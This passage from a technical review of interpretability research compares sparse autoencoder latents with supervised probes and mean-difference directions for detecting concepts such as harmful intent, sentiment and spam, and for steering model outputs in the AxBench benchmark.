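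The public SAEs for this chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user messages. When Smith and colleagues trained them further on real conversations, the best single latent improved considerably and came close to the dense probe in some cases, but overall only about half of the gap closed. The loss from reconstruction on the shifted set fell only from 0.048 to 0.039, so the chat data may have helped more by concentrating the concept in fewer latents than by recovering missing information.

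Training new SAEs on chats from scratch worked no better than continuing with the old ones. Adding the prompts from the probing experiment to the SAE's training text made no significant difference. The results agree with those of Kissane and colleagues on the value of chat data, but a lack of relevant text can't fully explain why no latent matched the probe.

The SAE also contributed to the dense probe's success. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the dense probe might also have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on the shifted set.

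They offer several explanations for the remaining gap. Harmful intent, as the labels define it, may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. The SAE may have distorted the relevant concepts or missed some of them. It may also have equally good latents for accidental patterns, in which case training a sparse classifier would not favor the right ones. They suspect a mixture of these. Better training could fix distorted or missing concepts. But even a perfect SAE could have latents for accidental patterns, and harmful intent would still not be a simple combination of concepts if the model does not represent it that way.

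### Prompts about biological weapons

Anthropic had reported more favourable results in 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. They present the work as preliminary. One experiment used a small 18-layer model, and another used Claude 3 Sonnet with a dictionary of a million latents. The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one called "human".

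On the synthetic sets, a classifier using the latents did about as well as one using the raw activations, or slightly better. On the "human" set in the Sonnet experiment, the classifier using raw activations did slightly better. The latents had the clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

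All of these results come from a logistic regression that could use any latent in the dictionary, with an L1 penalty to limit how many it used, so none of them is for a single latent. Bricken and colleagues also took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while other studies that test single latents or small groups often use the activation at one token. They had also trained the SAE on extra biology text, which improved the results on every set except the "human" one.

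Of the classifiers tested, decision trees, which classify a prompt by a short series of yes-or-no tests, came closest to using single latents. The three tests in one simplified tree checked whether latents for dangerous pathogens, airborne dispersal and keeping a pathogen viable had fired. These trees were less accurate than logistic regression, but they suggest why one latent might not be enough here, since a harmful request can combine several subjects that are harmless separately.

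A classifier trained only on the reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the latents. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty makes latents fire too weakly, which leaves some of each latent's direction in the error. When the latents alone did worse than raw activations, adding the error to them closed the gap.

The two companies' findings probably differ more because of how they combined information across the prompt than because of anything about harmful intent. Taking the maximum over tokens suits latents, because a latent is usually inactive and a high value anywhere shows that its pattern occurred. A single entry of a raw activation vector has no particular meaning, and the maxima of different entries can come from different tokens, so the method works poorly there. Bricken and colleagues applied the maximum to both, although they also tested both at the last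 token. Smith and colleagues found only a small benefit from the maximum in their task, and suggest that this is because Gemma already collects the evidence of harm at the marker token that ends the user's message.

### More than a hundred datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* to test whether the favourable result was typical. The tasks range from whether a text contains the phrase "living room" to whether one sentence follows logically from another. The researchers recorded layer 20 activations in Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

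Kantamneni and colleagues built SAE probes by selecting the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between the classes and fitting a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers. They then imagined someone who tries every method, keeps the one that scores best on validation data, and uses it on new examples. If SAE probes are useful for some tasks, adding them to this person's options should raise the score on the new examples.

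With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in four ways, expecting that a small set of meaningful inputs would help more when the labels gave less guidance:

- They reduced the training set to as few as 2 examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples between 5% and 95%.
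- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- On eight tasks, they tested the probes on altered texts, for example in another language.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. For noisy labels and altered texts, the validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression instead. The SAE probe often generalised worse to the altered texts, consistent with the result on harmful intent.

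They also tested Anthropic's approach of taking the maximum over tokens, on about 60 of the datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token won on 2.2% of datasets. With the maximum, they won on 19.6% against last-token baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the raw activations a better way to combine tokens, with a probe that learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \operatorname{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v),$$

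where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ determines what the probe reads from it. With this probe among the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Each of these rates corresponds to only a dozen wins or fewer, so the exact percentages mean little. The drop still suggests that much of the apparent advantage of latents came from a weak competitor. Kantamneni and colleagues could not test Anthropic's own dataset, which might be one of the minority on which latents do win.

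### What the best single latents detect

Kantamneni and colleagues also searched a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for the best single-latent classifier for each task. They took the 128 latents with the largest activation differences and tested each one by itself. The table shows some of the results they discuss. They chose these results for being interesting, so the scores don't indicate how well single latents do on average.

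| Task | What the best latent appears to detect | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text contains "living room" | Living rooms and parlours | 0.999 |
| News topic (three tasks) | Length of the text | 0.988–0.991 |
| Fake news | Conspiracy theories and secretive organisations | 0.968 |
| Athlete plays basketball | Basketball teams and players | 0.943 |
| Spam | Text messaging | 0.907 |
| Historical figure is male | References to women | 0.892 |
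| Person is an actor | Well-known actors | 0.830 |
| Text is by GPT-3.5, not a person | Full stops and other punctuation | 0.816 |
| Headline is from Obama's presidency | Strings of numbers | 0.782 |

A single latent can evidently classify some concepts almost perfectly, but a latent can score highly without representing the concept. The same latent was best for all three news topics, and it separated the classes by a difference in length unrelated to topic. In the GPT-3.5 task, the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A probe can make the same error. When the researchers ran the logistic regression probe for that task on a large collection of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

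When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test texts into French, the AUROC of the latent for living rooms dropped from 0.99 to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase for "living room". A latent for laboratory equipment did about as well on the French texts, at 0.65. The living room latent therefore represents the English phrase more than the idea, which the original dataset could not reveal because it was entirely in English.

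This seems to conflict with Anthropic's good results on translated prompts. The two experiments differ in the model, the SAE's training text and the number of latents. A classifier with many latents can include some that respond to a subject in several languages, whereas a single-latent classifier has no others to use if its latent misses a language.

Sometimes a latent appears to misclassify an example because the dataset's label is wrong. In a dictionary of about a million latents, a latent that fires on ungrammatical text had an AUROC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a dataset of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Many of its apparent errors were sentences labelled as grammatical that plainly were not. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with the dataset's label on 25% of them.

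Against these new judgements, the single latent, a 128-latent SAE probe and the logistic regression were about equally accurate. On only the sentences where the judges rejected the original label, the single latent did best and the logistic regression worst. Since the overall accuracies were similar, the latent must have done somewhat worse on the correctly labelled sentences. Agreement with a probe is therefore an imperfect measure of a latent's quality, because the probe can learn to reproduce mistakes in its labels, while the SAE learned the latent's direction without using those labels.

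### Choosing with very few positive examples

Single latents might be most useful when someone has only a few examples of the behaviour to detect, because a probe has to learn thousands of weights from those examples, while a person using a latent only has to choose which one to use. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested many kinds of probe on recognising spam with Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers with Llama 3.3 70B, using 1 to 10 positive examples. They compared balanced training sets with sets that contained many negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

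The extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were almost zero. On text-message spam, which was not in the probes' training data, the extra negatives raised the AUROC slightly but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Doubling the number of positive examples by having a language model write more also improved the probes, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding more than that made the probes worse, probably because the probes learned the language model's style.

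The SAE probes in these tests use 1,024 latents, so they don't show how well a single latent would classify, but negative examples should help in choosing one. The dictionary for the spam task has an L0 of 408, so a single spam message, read at one token, might activate about 400 latents. With no other examples, there is no way to tell the latent for spam from latents for English, email or the end of a sentence. Ordinary messages can rule out the latents that also fire on them, but not a latent that happens to match the topic of the one spam message, so a few varied spam messages would still be necessary.

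### Positive and negative sentiment

The best latent for deciding whether a historical figure is male fires on references to women. A classifier can use this latent by giving it a negative weight, but the latent's decoder direction would probably have a negative cosine with the mean difference for "male". One-latent accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the two sides of a contrast have one latent or two, which matters for geometry.

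Sentiment has the same structure. A mean difference or a probe can represent it with one direction, positive at one end and negative at the other. A latent's activation can't go below zero, so an ordinary SAE needs one latent for each end. Write $d_+$ and $d_-$ for their decoder directions, each of length 1, and suppose that nothing else differs between positive and negative reviews. The identity for the mean difference then has two terms,

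$$\Delta\mu = a\,d_+ - b\,d_-,$$

where $a$ is how much more strongly the positive latent fires on positive reviews and $b$ how much more strongly the negative latent fires on negative ones. If $a = b$ and the decoder directions have a cosine of $c$ with each other, the positive latent's cosine with the mean difference is

$$\frac{1-c}{\sqrt{2(1-c)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}},$$

and the negative latent's has the same size with the opposite sign.

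If the two decoder directions are exactly opposite ($c = -1$), each latent lies exactly along the mean difference. If they are at right angles, each latent's absolute cosine with the mean difference is only 0.71, even if both latents are perfect. If the directions share a component, such as one for expressing an opinion, the match is worse still, falling to 0.59 at $c = 0.3$. The cosines also depend on how much each latent changes. If the directions are at right angles and the positive latent changes three times as much as the negative one, their cosines are 0.95 and −0.32.

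The cosine between the positive-sentiment latent and the mean difference also depends on the comparison group. If a researcher subtracts the mean for neutral reviews instead of negative ones, and the negative latent is inactive on both positive and neutral reviews, its term drops out of the mean difference. The positive latent can then match the mean difference fully, whatever the angle between the two latents.

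Using one latent instead of two also affects detection. Suppose each latent fires on 80% of the reviews with its own sentiment and on none of the others. The positive latent alone has an AUROC of 0.90, and subtracting the negative latent's activation from it raises the AUROC to 0.98. Accuracy with a single cut-off stays at 90%, however, because 20% of the reviews in each class still activate neither latent.

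### Pairs of opposite latents

SAEs do learn pairs of latents that point in opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma Scope. For each latent $i$ they computed

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $e$ is an encoder direction and $d$ a decoder direction. The score is high when another latent points the opposite way in both respects, because the product of two negative cosines is positive. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but Sun and colleagues did not observe such duplicates.

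Most of the dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. For an opposite pair, a score above 0.9 means the decoder directions have a cosine below −0.9. If both latents change equally between the two classes, each direction then has a cosine of at least 0.97 with the mean difference. Similar pairs appeared in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs.

The pairs seem to come from the activations rather than from an accident of training. Sun and colleagues removed the dimensions spanned by dense latents from one layer's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. It had far fewer dense latents than an SAE trained after removing the dimensions of an equal number of ordinary latents. The dense latents therefore reflect something present in the activations on much of the text, and the SAE uses two latents to describe each such line in activation space.

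It is uncertain whether sentiment works this way. Sun and colleagues identify classes of dense latent for position in the text, the current topic, the uncertainty of the next word, initial letters, parts of speech and the main direction of variation, but none for sentiment. Latents with high scores also tended to fire frequently, so a sentiment latent that is active only on strongly worded text is less likely to have an exact opposite.

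Some pairs of opposite latents change their meaning with the context. In one text, a pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues steered with the 11 most effective pairs, a language model given examples of what the latents had fired on in the same text could nearly always match the result to one side of the pair. Given examples from other texts, it rated 53–80% of the results unclear. If a labelled dataset contrasts two recurring subjects, such a latent could separate them well without representing either subject in other texts.

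There is also some evidence that SAEs lose information about sentiment even when all the latents are kept. In *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, a forum post on two small Pythia models, classifiers of positive and negative reviews were consistently less accurate with all the latents than with the original activations. The author was not sure whether the SAEs or a mistake in the set-up caused the difference.

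### An encoder that scores by cosine

The standard way to test single latents is the one-latent probing test in SAEBench, which includes sentiment among its tasks. The cosine-scoring encoder in *Size Doesn't Matter*, which raised the average accuracy on this test from 0.667 to about 0.81, computes

$$e^{b}\,\lVert x\rVert^{a}\cos(x, w_i) + b_i,$$

where $x$ is the activation after subtracting the decoder's constant, $w_i$ is the latent's encoder direction, and $a$, $b$ and $b_i$ are learned. With $a = 1$ this is the ordinary encoder's dot product, up to scale, and with $a = 0$ the length has no effect. Training settled at about 0.26 when all latents shared one value of $a$, and at an average of 0.08 when each had its own.

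The gains on Qwen3-8B were largest for identifying human languages and programming languages, but the average gain was still 9.1 points without those two tasks. The ordinary encoder did better only on sentiment, by 3.5 points. The proposed explanation is that activation length carries information about sentiment. That would make sense if stronger opinions produced longer activations, though the test scores alone can't show this.

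The two SAEs shared 8,661 latents, where a pair counted as shared only if both its activations and its decoder directions were similar. When each classifier could use only these latents, the difference in accuracy fell from 14.9 points to 2.0. *Size Doesn't Matter* concludes that most of the gain comes from concepts that the ordinary SAE never learned. Another of its experiments makes this less certain, because applying the other scoring rule to an already trained dictionary, without changing any weights, moved the accuracy to match the new rule. The ordinary SAE may therefore have contained the useful directions, but its scoring rule may have kept them from showing up in the activations. The first comparison would have counted latents with similar directions but different activations as unmatched.

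This second experiment matters more for the match between latents and supervised directions, because it means that a latent can become a much better or worse classifier while its decoder direction, and therefore its cosine with the mean difference, stays the same.

The size of the improvement may not carry over to other SAEs. On the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors, the ordinary SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. This made it a weak baseline in at least this respect, although an independently trained SAE did similarly badly. The gain was 3.4 points on Gemma 2 2B, and the advantage disappeared in the deep layers of three models that normalise their activations differently.

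### How far to trust one-latent scores

SAEBench scores vary even for the same SAE, because the test involves random choices. Chanin ran the test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents. The standard one-latent version gave an average accuracy of 0.722, with a standard deviation of 0.009. From this he calculates that two single runs should differ by at least 0.035 before one trusts the difference. For a version that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, the average was 0.763 and the threshold was 0.004.

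The gain from cosine scoring is far above both thresholds and is averaged over three training runs. The reversal on sentiment is much less secure, because its 3.5 points only equal the threshold for an average over several tasks, and a single task usually varies more. The SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues built from reproducible latents scored only 0.017 higher than a standard one, which is also too little to count as an improvement on the basis of single runs.

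Differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. Chanin trained four slightly different kinds of Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. On the standard one-latent test, each seed gave a different winner. The version of the test with 113 datasets could detect a real but small difference between the four kinds. Results for one latent also don't predict results for ten. The standard test's rankings of these SAEs with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4.

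He advises against using two other SAEBench tests, which measure how cleanly one can remove a concept by switching off latents. At some settings, scores on both fell as the SAEs trained for longer. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that the best weighting for the levels of a Matryoshka SAE depended on which of these two tests they used. Given the problems with the tests, that difference may reflect the tests more than the SAEs.

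A score can be consistent without measuring the intended concept. In the 113 datasets, one latent separates news topics by length, and another separates machine-written texts by punctuation. Repeating the test would give nearly the same scores because these shortcuts are in the data.

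## Five hundred concepts named after a latent

The comparisons so far start with a concept and look for a matching latent. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues for detecting and steering concepts, starts with latents instead. Wu and colleagues took latents from Gemma Scope, used each one's automatically generated description as a concept, had a language model write texts containing that concept, and fitted supervised directions to those texts. Every concept therefore has a latent that should represent it, if the description is right.

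### From a description to a set of texts

A language model wrote the descriptions after seeing text on which each latent fires strongly. Two examples are "references to debugging processes and tools" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts". AxBench has 500 such concepts for each of four layers: 10 and 20 in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and 20 and 31 in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) reports that each concept has 72 training texts that contain it and 72 that do not, plus 36 of each for testing.

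The latent and the texts are linked only by the description. If Wu and colleagues had sorted texts by whether the latent fires, the latent's own term in the identity for the mean difference would have been positive by construction. Because the link is a description, the texts may be about something broader or narrower than what the latent detects, or about something else. The supervised directions then reflect the content of the texts rather than what the latent detects.

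For steering, the researchers add a direction to the activations while the model answers ordinary instructions, including maths problems and coding tasks. Another language model gives each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 0.2 give a score of 0.5.

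The table shows averages over the four settings from Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, a page that also ranks steering methods.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent reselected with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
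| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | – |
| Latent that the description came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The leaderboard has no cosines, so it compares the directions by what they do and not by their angles.

### Choosing another latent for the same description

The original latents are poor detectors of the concepts in their own descriptions, with an average AUROC of 0.695. The average doesn't show whether the descriptions are all mediocre matches or a mixture of good and useless ones. It would be 0.695 if each latent fired in 39% of the texts with its concept and in none of the others, but also if 39% of the latents separated the texts perfectly and the rest did no better than guessing.

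Wu and colleagues also used the labelled texts to reselect the latent for each concept. They scored each text by a latent's highest activation on any token, calculated every latent's AUROC on the training texts, and measured the best one on the test texts. This raised the average AUROC to 0.917 and closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the mean difference. The share of the gap closed ranged from 82% at layer 20 of the 2B model to 95% at layer 31 of the 9B model.

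Chance can't explain the average test AUROC of 0.917, even though the search covered about 16,000 latents with only 144 texts. With 72 texts in each class, the AUROC of a useless detector has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the best of 16,000 useless latents would reach about 0.69 on the training texts and fall back to 0.5 on the test texts.

For many descriptions, the dictionary contained a latent that detected the concept much better than the one the description came from. Part of the apparent mismatch between latents and supervised directions therefore comes from how the latents are labeled, not from the dictionary itself. The gap that remains after reselection is fairly small. The mean difference ranks a text without the concept above one with it in about 6% of pairs, and the reselected latent does so in about 8%.

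A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, almost the same as the reselected latents, and beat them at layer 20 of the 2B model (0.931 against 0.911). Many of these concepts evidently have a characteristic vocabulary. A latent for one common word in the generated texts could therefore score well without representing the concept, as the latents for text length and punctuation did on other datasets. The reselected latents' performance does not establish that the dictionary has the right latent for nearly every description.

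### Grouping activations around exemplars

Rumbelow's own method gives another reason for caution. It doesn't train an SAE at all. It subtracts a fixed centre $\mu$ from each activation and scales the result to length 1. If the new vector is close enough to a stored example, called an exemplar, it joins that exemplar's region. Otherwise, it becomes the exemplar of a new region. A distance threshold sets how fine the regions are, and nobody has to choose their number in advance. Each region $C$ then has a direction, the average of its members:

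$$m \propto \sum_{a \in C} \frac{a - \mu}{\lVert a - \mu \rVert}.$$

Rumbelow chose one region per concept, using the same labelled texts and rule as for the reselected latents. Each text's score was the highest cosine between the region's direction and the activation of any token, after centring. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with 5,796 regions, the average AUROC was 0.937 for the chosen regions, compared with 0.911 for the reselected latents and 0.946 for both the mean difference and the probe.

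The formula may explain why the regions come so close to the mean difference. Apart from scaling, a region's direction is itself a mean difference, between the region's members and a typical activation. Clustering selects the members, whereas a supervised method would use labels. Averaging matters a great deal, since using each region's single exemplar as the direction gave only 0.832.

The regions' lead over the latents is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from scoring by cosine, which also improved one-latent detection in *Size Doesn't Matter*. Scoring Gemma Scope's decoder directions by cosine would show how much. The regions' 0.937 is also the best score from ten configurations on the test texts. With averaged directions, the other four region sizes scored 0.889 to 0.930.

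The lowest of those figures, an average AUROC of 0.889, comes from a dictionary of just 226 regions. With 500 concepts to cover, at least 274 of them must reuse a region that also serves another concept. A high detection score in AxBench therefore doesn't require a unit specific to the concept, and at least some of the reselected latents must also score well without being specific to their concept.

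### Good detectors that steer badly

The methods rank quite differently at steering than at detection. The probe nearly matches the mean difference at detection but scores less than half as high at steering, consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's results. Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, steers far better than any direction in the table.

Reselecting the latent greatly improved detection but not steering. The average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, and the reselected latents did worse in three of the four settings. Bad descriptions therefore explain much of the mismatch in detection but apparently not the weak steering. If they were the only problem, a latent that detects the described concept should also be better at producing it.

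Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) reply in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that people have been choosing latents by the wrong criterion. They argue that the latents that respond to a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that produce it in the output. Both the descriptions and the AUROC used for reselection are based on how latents respond to inputs.

To test this, they first list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction favours most, using the same method as Kazei. Call the list $\ell$. They then collect 20 to 100 sentences on which the latent fires strongly and take the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the input score is

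$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|},$$

the share of the tokens that also appear in the list.

The output score comes from an intervention. Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and raise the latent's activation by ten times that of the most active latent. They find the token in $\ell$ that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and calculate

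$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}},$$

where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor with the rank is close to 1 for any token likely to matter. An output score of 0.1 therefore means roughly that a strong push gives one of the latent's favoured tokens a 10% chance of coming next.

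A latent can have a high input score and still be of little use for steering. One in layer 8 fires on "primary" and promotes variants of the same word, which gives it an input score of 0.82, but its output score is practically zero. Moderate steering with it has no clear effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promotes words for hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

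### How separate the two kinds are

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few latents scored high on both. Steering with those few tended to produce words that often accompany the favoured token, rather than the token itself. For instance, steering with a latent for "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

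Part of this separation arises because the input score requires a latent to fire on the same tokens it promotes. Late in the model, activations mainly serve to predict the next token, so a latent that promotes "hair" would naturally fire on the word before it, such as "her". Its input score is then zero even if it fires in nearly every sentence about hair. A latent that fires on "terrible" and promotes "awful" could also have a low input score while detecting negative opinions very well. A low input score is therefore poor evidence that a latent can't detect a concept. The AxBench result, in which selecting for detection failed to improve steering, supports the general claim more directly.

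The output score measures only the next token after one short opening, so it could miss a latent that shifts the topic gradually over several sentences.

To see whether output scores predict steering, Arad and colleagues generated 50 short continuations per latent and counted how many of the latent's 20 favoured tokens appeared in each. Without a filter, the average was about 0.5–0.6. Removing latents with output scores below 0.01, about 60% of the total, raised the average by around 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average reached 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. The filter also helped within later layers alone, where the unfiltered average was already about 0.8, so its benefit doesn't come only from selecting later layers. The test is somewhat circular, however, because the output score and the measure of success both count tokens from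 the same list.

### Filtered latents on AxBench

AxBench is a better test because a language model judges the replies against the description, not against the list of tokens. Arad and colleagues ran its steering task on the 9B model, with these results:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents in the new runs, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
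| Latents in the new runs, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Latents in the new runs, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference, published | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (finetuning a small set of added weights), published | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over the published scores for latents. They also report that their filtered latents rank first among representation-based methods at layer 31, though finetuning methods such as LoRA, which this ranking excludes, scored higher. At layer 20, they report 90.7% of the best method's score, but the correct figure is about 87%. The 90.7% equals the filtered latents' 0.546 divided by LoRA's 0.602, and ReFT-r1 scored higher than LoRA at that layer.

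Much of the threefold gain comes from a higher baseline rather than from the filter. Without filtering, the latents scored 1.5 times the published figure at layer 20 and 2.8 times at layer 31. Filtering raised those scores by 86% at layer 20 and by only 21% at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher baseline. Their judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini.

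The scores for the supervised methods come from the old conditions. If the new conditions also raised the mean-difference scores by factors of 1.5 and 2.8, they would be about 0.49 and 0.44, not far below those of the filtered latents, and ReFT-r1 would be well ahead at both layers. These adjusted scores are only illustrative, since a new judge may not raise every method's score by the same factor. Settling the ranking would require running all the methods under the same conditions.

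The filter also changes which concepts enter the average. Arad and colleagues don't report how many latents passed it on AxBench, but the average scores put an upper limit on the number. No score is below zero, so if the filtered and unfiltered averages come from the same replies, at most 54% of the concepts remained at layer 20 (0.293/0.546) and at most 82% at layer 31. The difference fits the pattern across layers, because layer 20 is in the middle of this 42-layer model, where output scores tend to be low.

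The published averages for the mean difference and ReFT-r1 cover all 500 concepts. The concepts that pass the filter may be easier for any method, for example because they have a few obvious words that the model can insert. Scoring the supervised directions on only those concepts would test this. The filter is still useful for finding latents worth steering with, and it needs no labelled examples. It is less useful to someone with a particular concept in mind, because it can reject the latent for that concept without finding a replacement.

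### Which side the benchmark favours

AxBench gives SAEs one clear advantage because every concept comes from an existing latent. Concepts the dictionary lacks, such as the missing London boroughs, would rarely be tested. Detecting harmful intent, where single latents did much worse than probes, is closer to the case where someone chooses the concept independently of the dictionary.

This setup also puts SAEs at a disadvantage. The original latent is tested against a description that another model wrote, while the mean difference and the probe are computed from texts that match the description by design. Reselection removes this handicap for detection, but it requires labels. Although the SAE still supplies the directions without supervision, the labels determine which one is chosen, so the 0.917 is no longer the score of a method that works without labelled examples.

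Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, change the labels themselves. They treat each latent as a ready-made probe whose label is unknown, and use datasets with many labels to find out what it detects. For each text of $n$ tokens, they calculate the share on which latent $i$ fires,

$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f_i(h_t) > 0],$$

and count the text as flagged if this share exceeds a threshold. They then compare the flagged texts with each label, using a version of F1 adjusted so that rare and common labels are comparable, and keep the threshold that gives the best match.

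When Jørgensen and Hansen selected and labelled latents with their full procedure, steering came close to the published LoRA score but did not fully match prompting. Using only the parts of the procedure that concern what a latent detects also produced latents with a surprisingly strong effect on the output. This supports label error as a cause of weak steering as well as weak detection, but it is in tension with the failure of reselection in AxBench.

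The matching rules may account for the difference. In AxBench, a latent can be selected for firing on a single telltale word in each text. Jørgensen and Hansen set the threshold at 5% of the tokens or higher, which favours latents that stay active through a passage, and these may be better at keeping a whole reply on a topic. Their concepts also come from the labels of existing datasets rather than descriptions of latents, so the two studies differ in their concepts as well as their matching rules.

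More interpretable SAEs do not reliably steer better either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks whole SAEs by interpretability and by steering, and reports a Kendall correlation of about 0.30 between the two rankings. If there are no ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs is also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest for sparse SAEs and sometimes turned negative when many latents were active, although Jørgensen and Hansen found usable latents at both low and high L0. A more direct test of the label explanation would keep all 500 AxBench concepts, choose a latent for each by what it makes the model write on some instructions, and score it on others.
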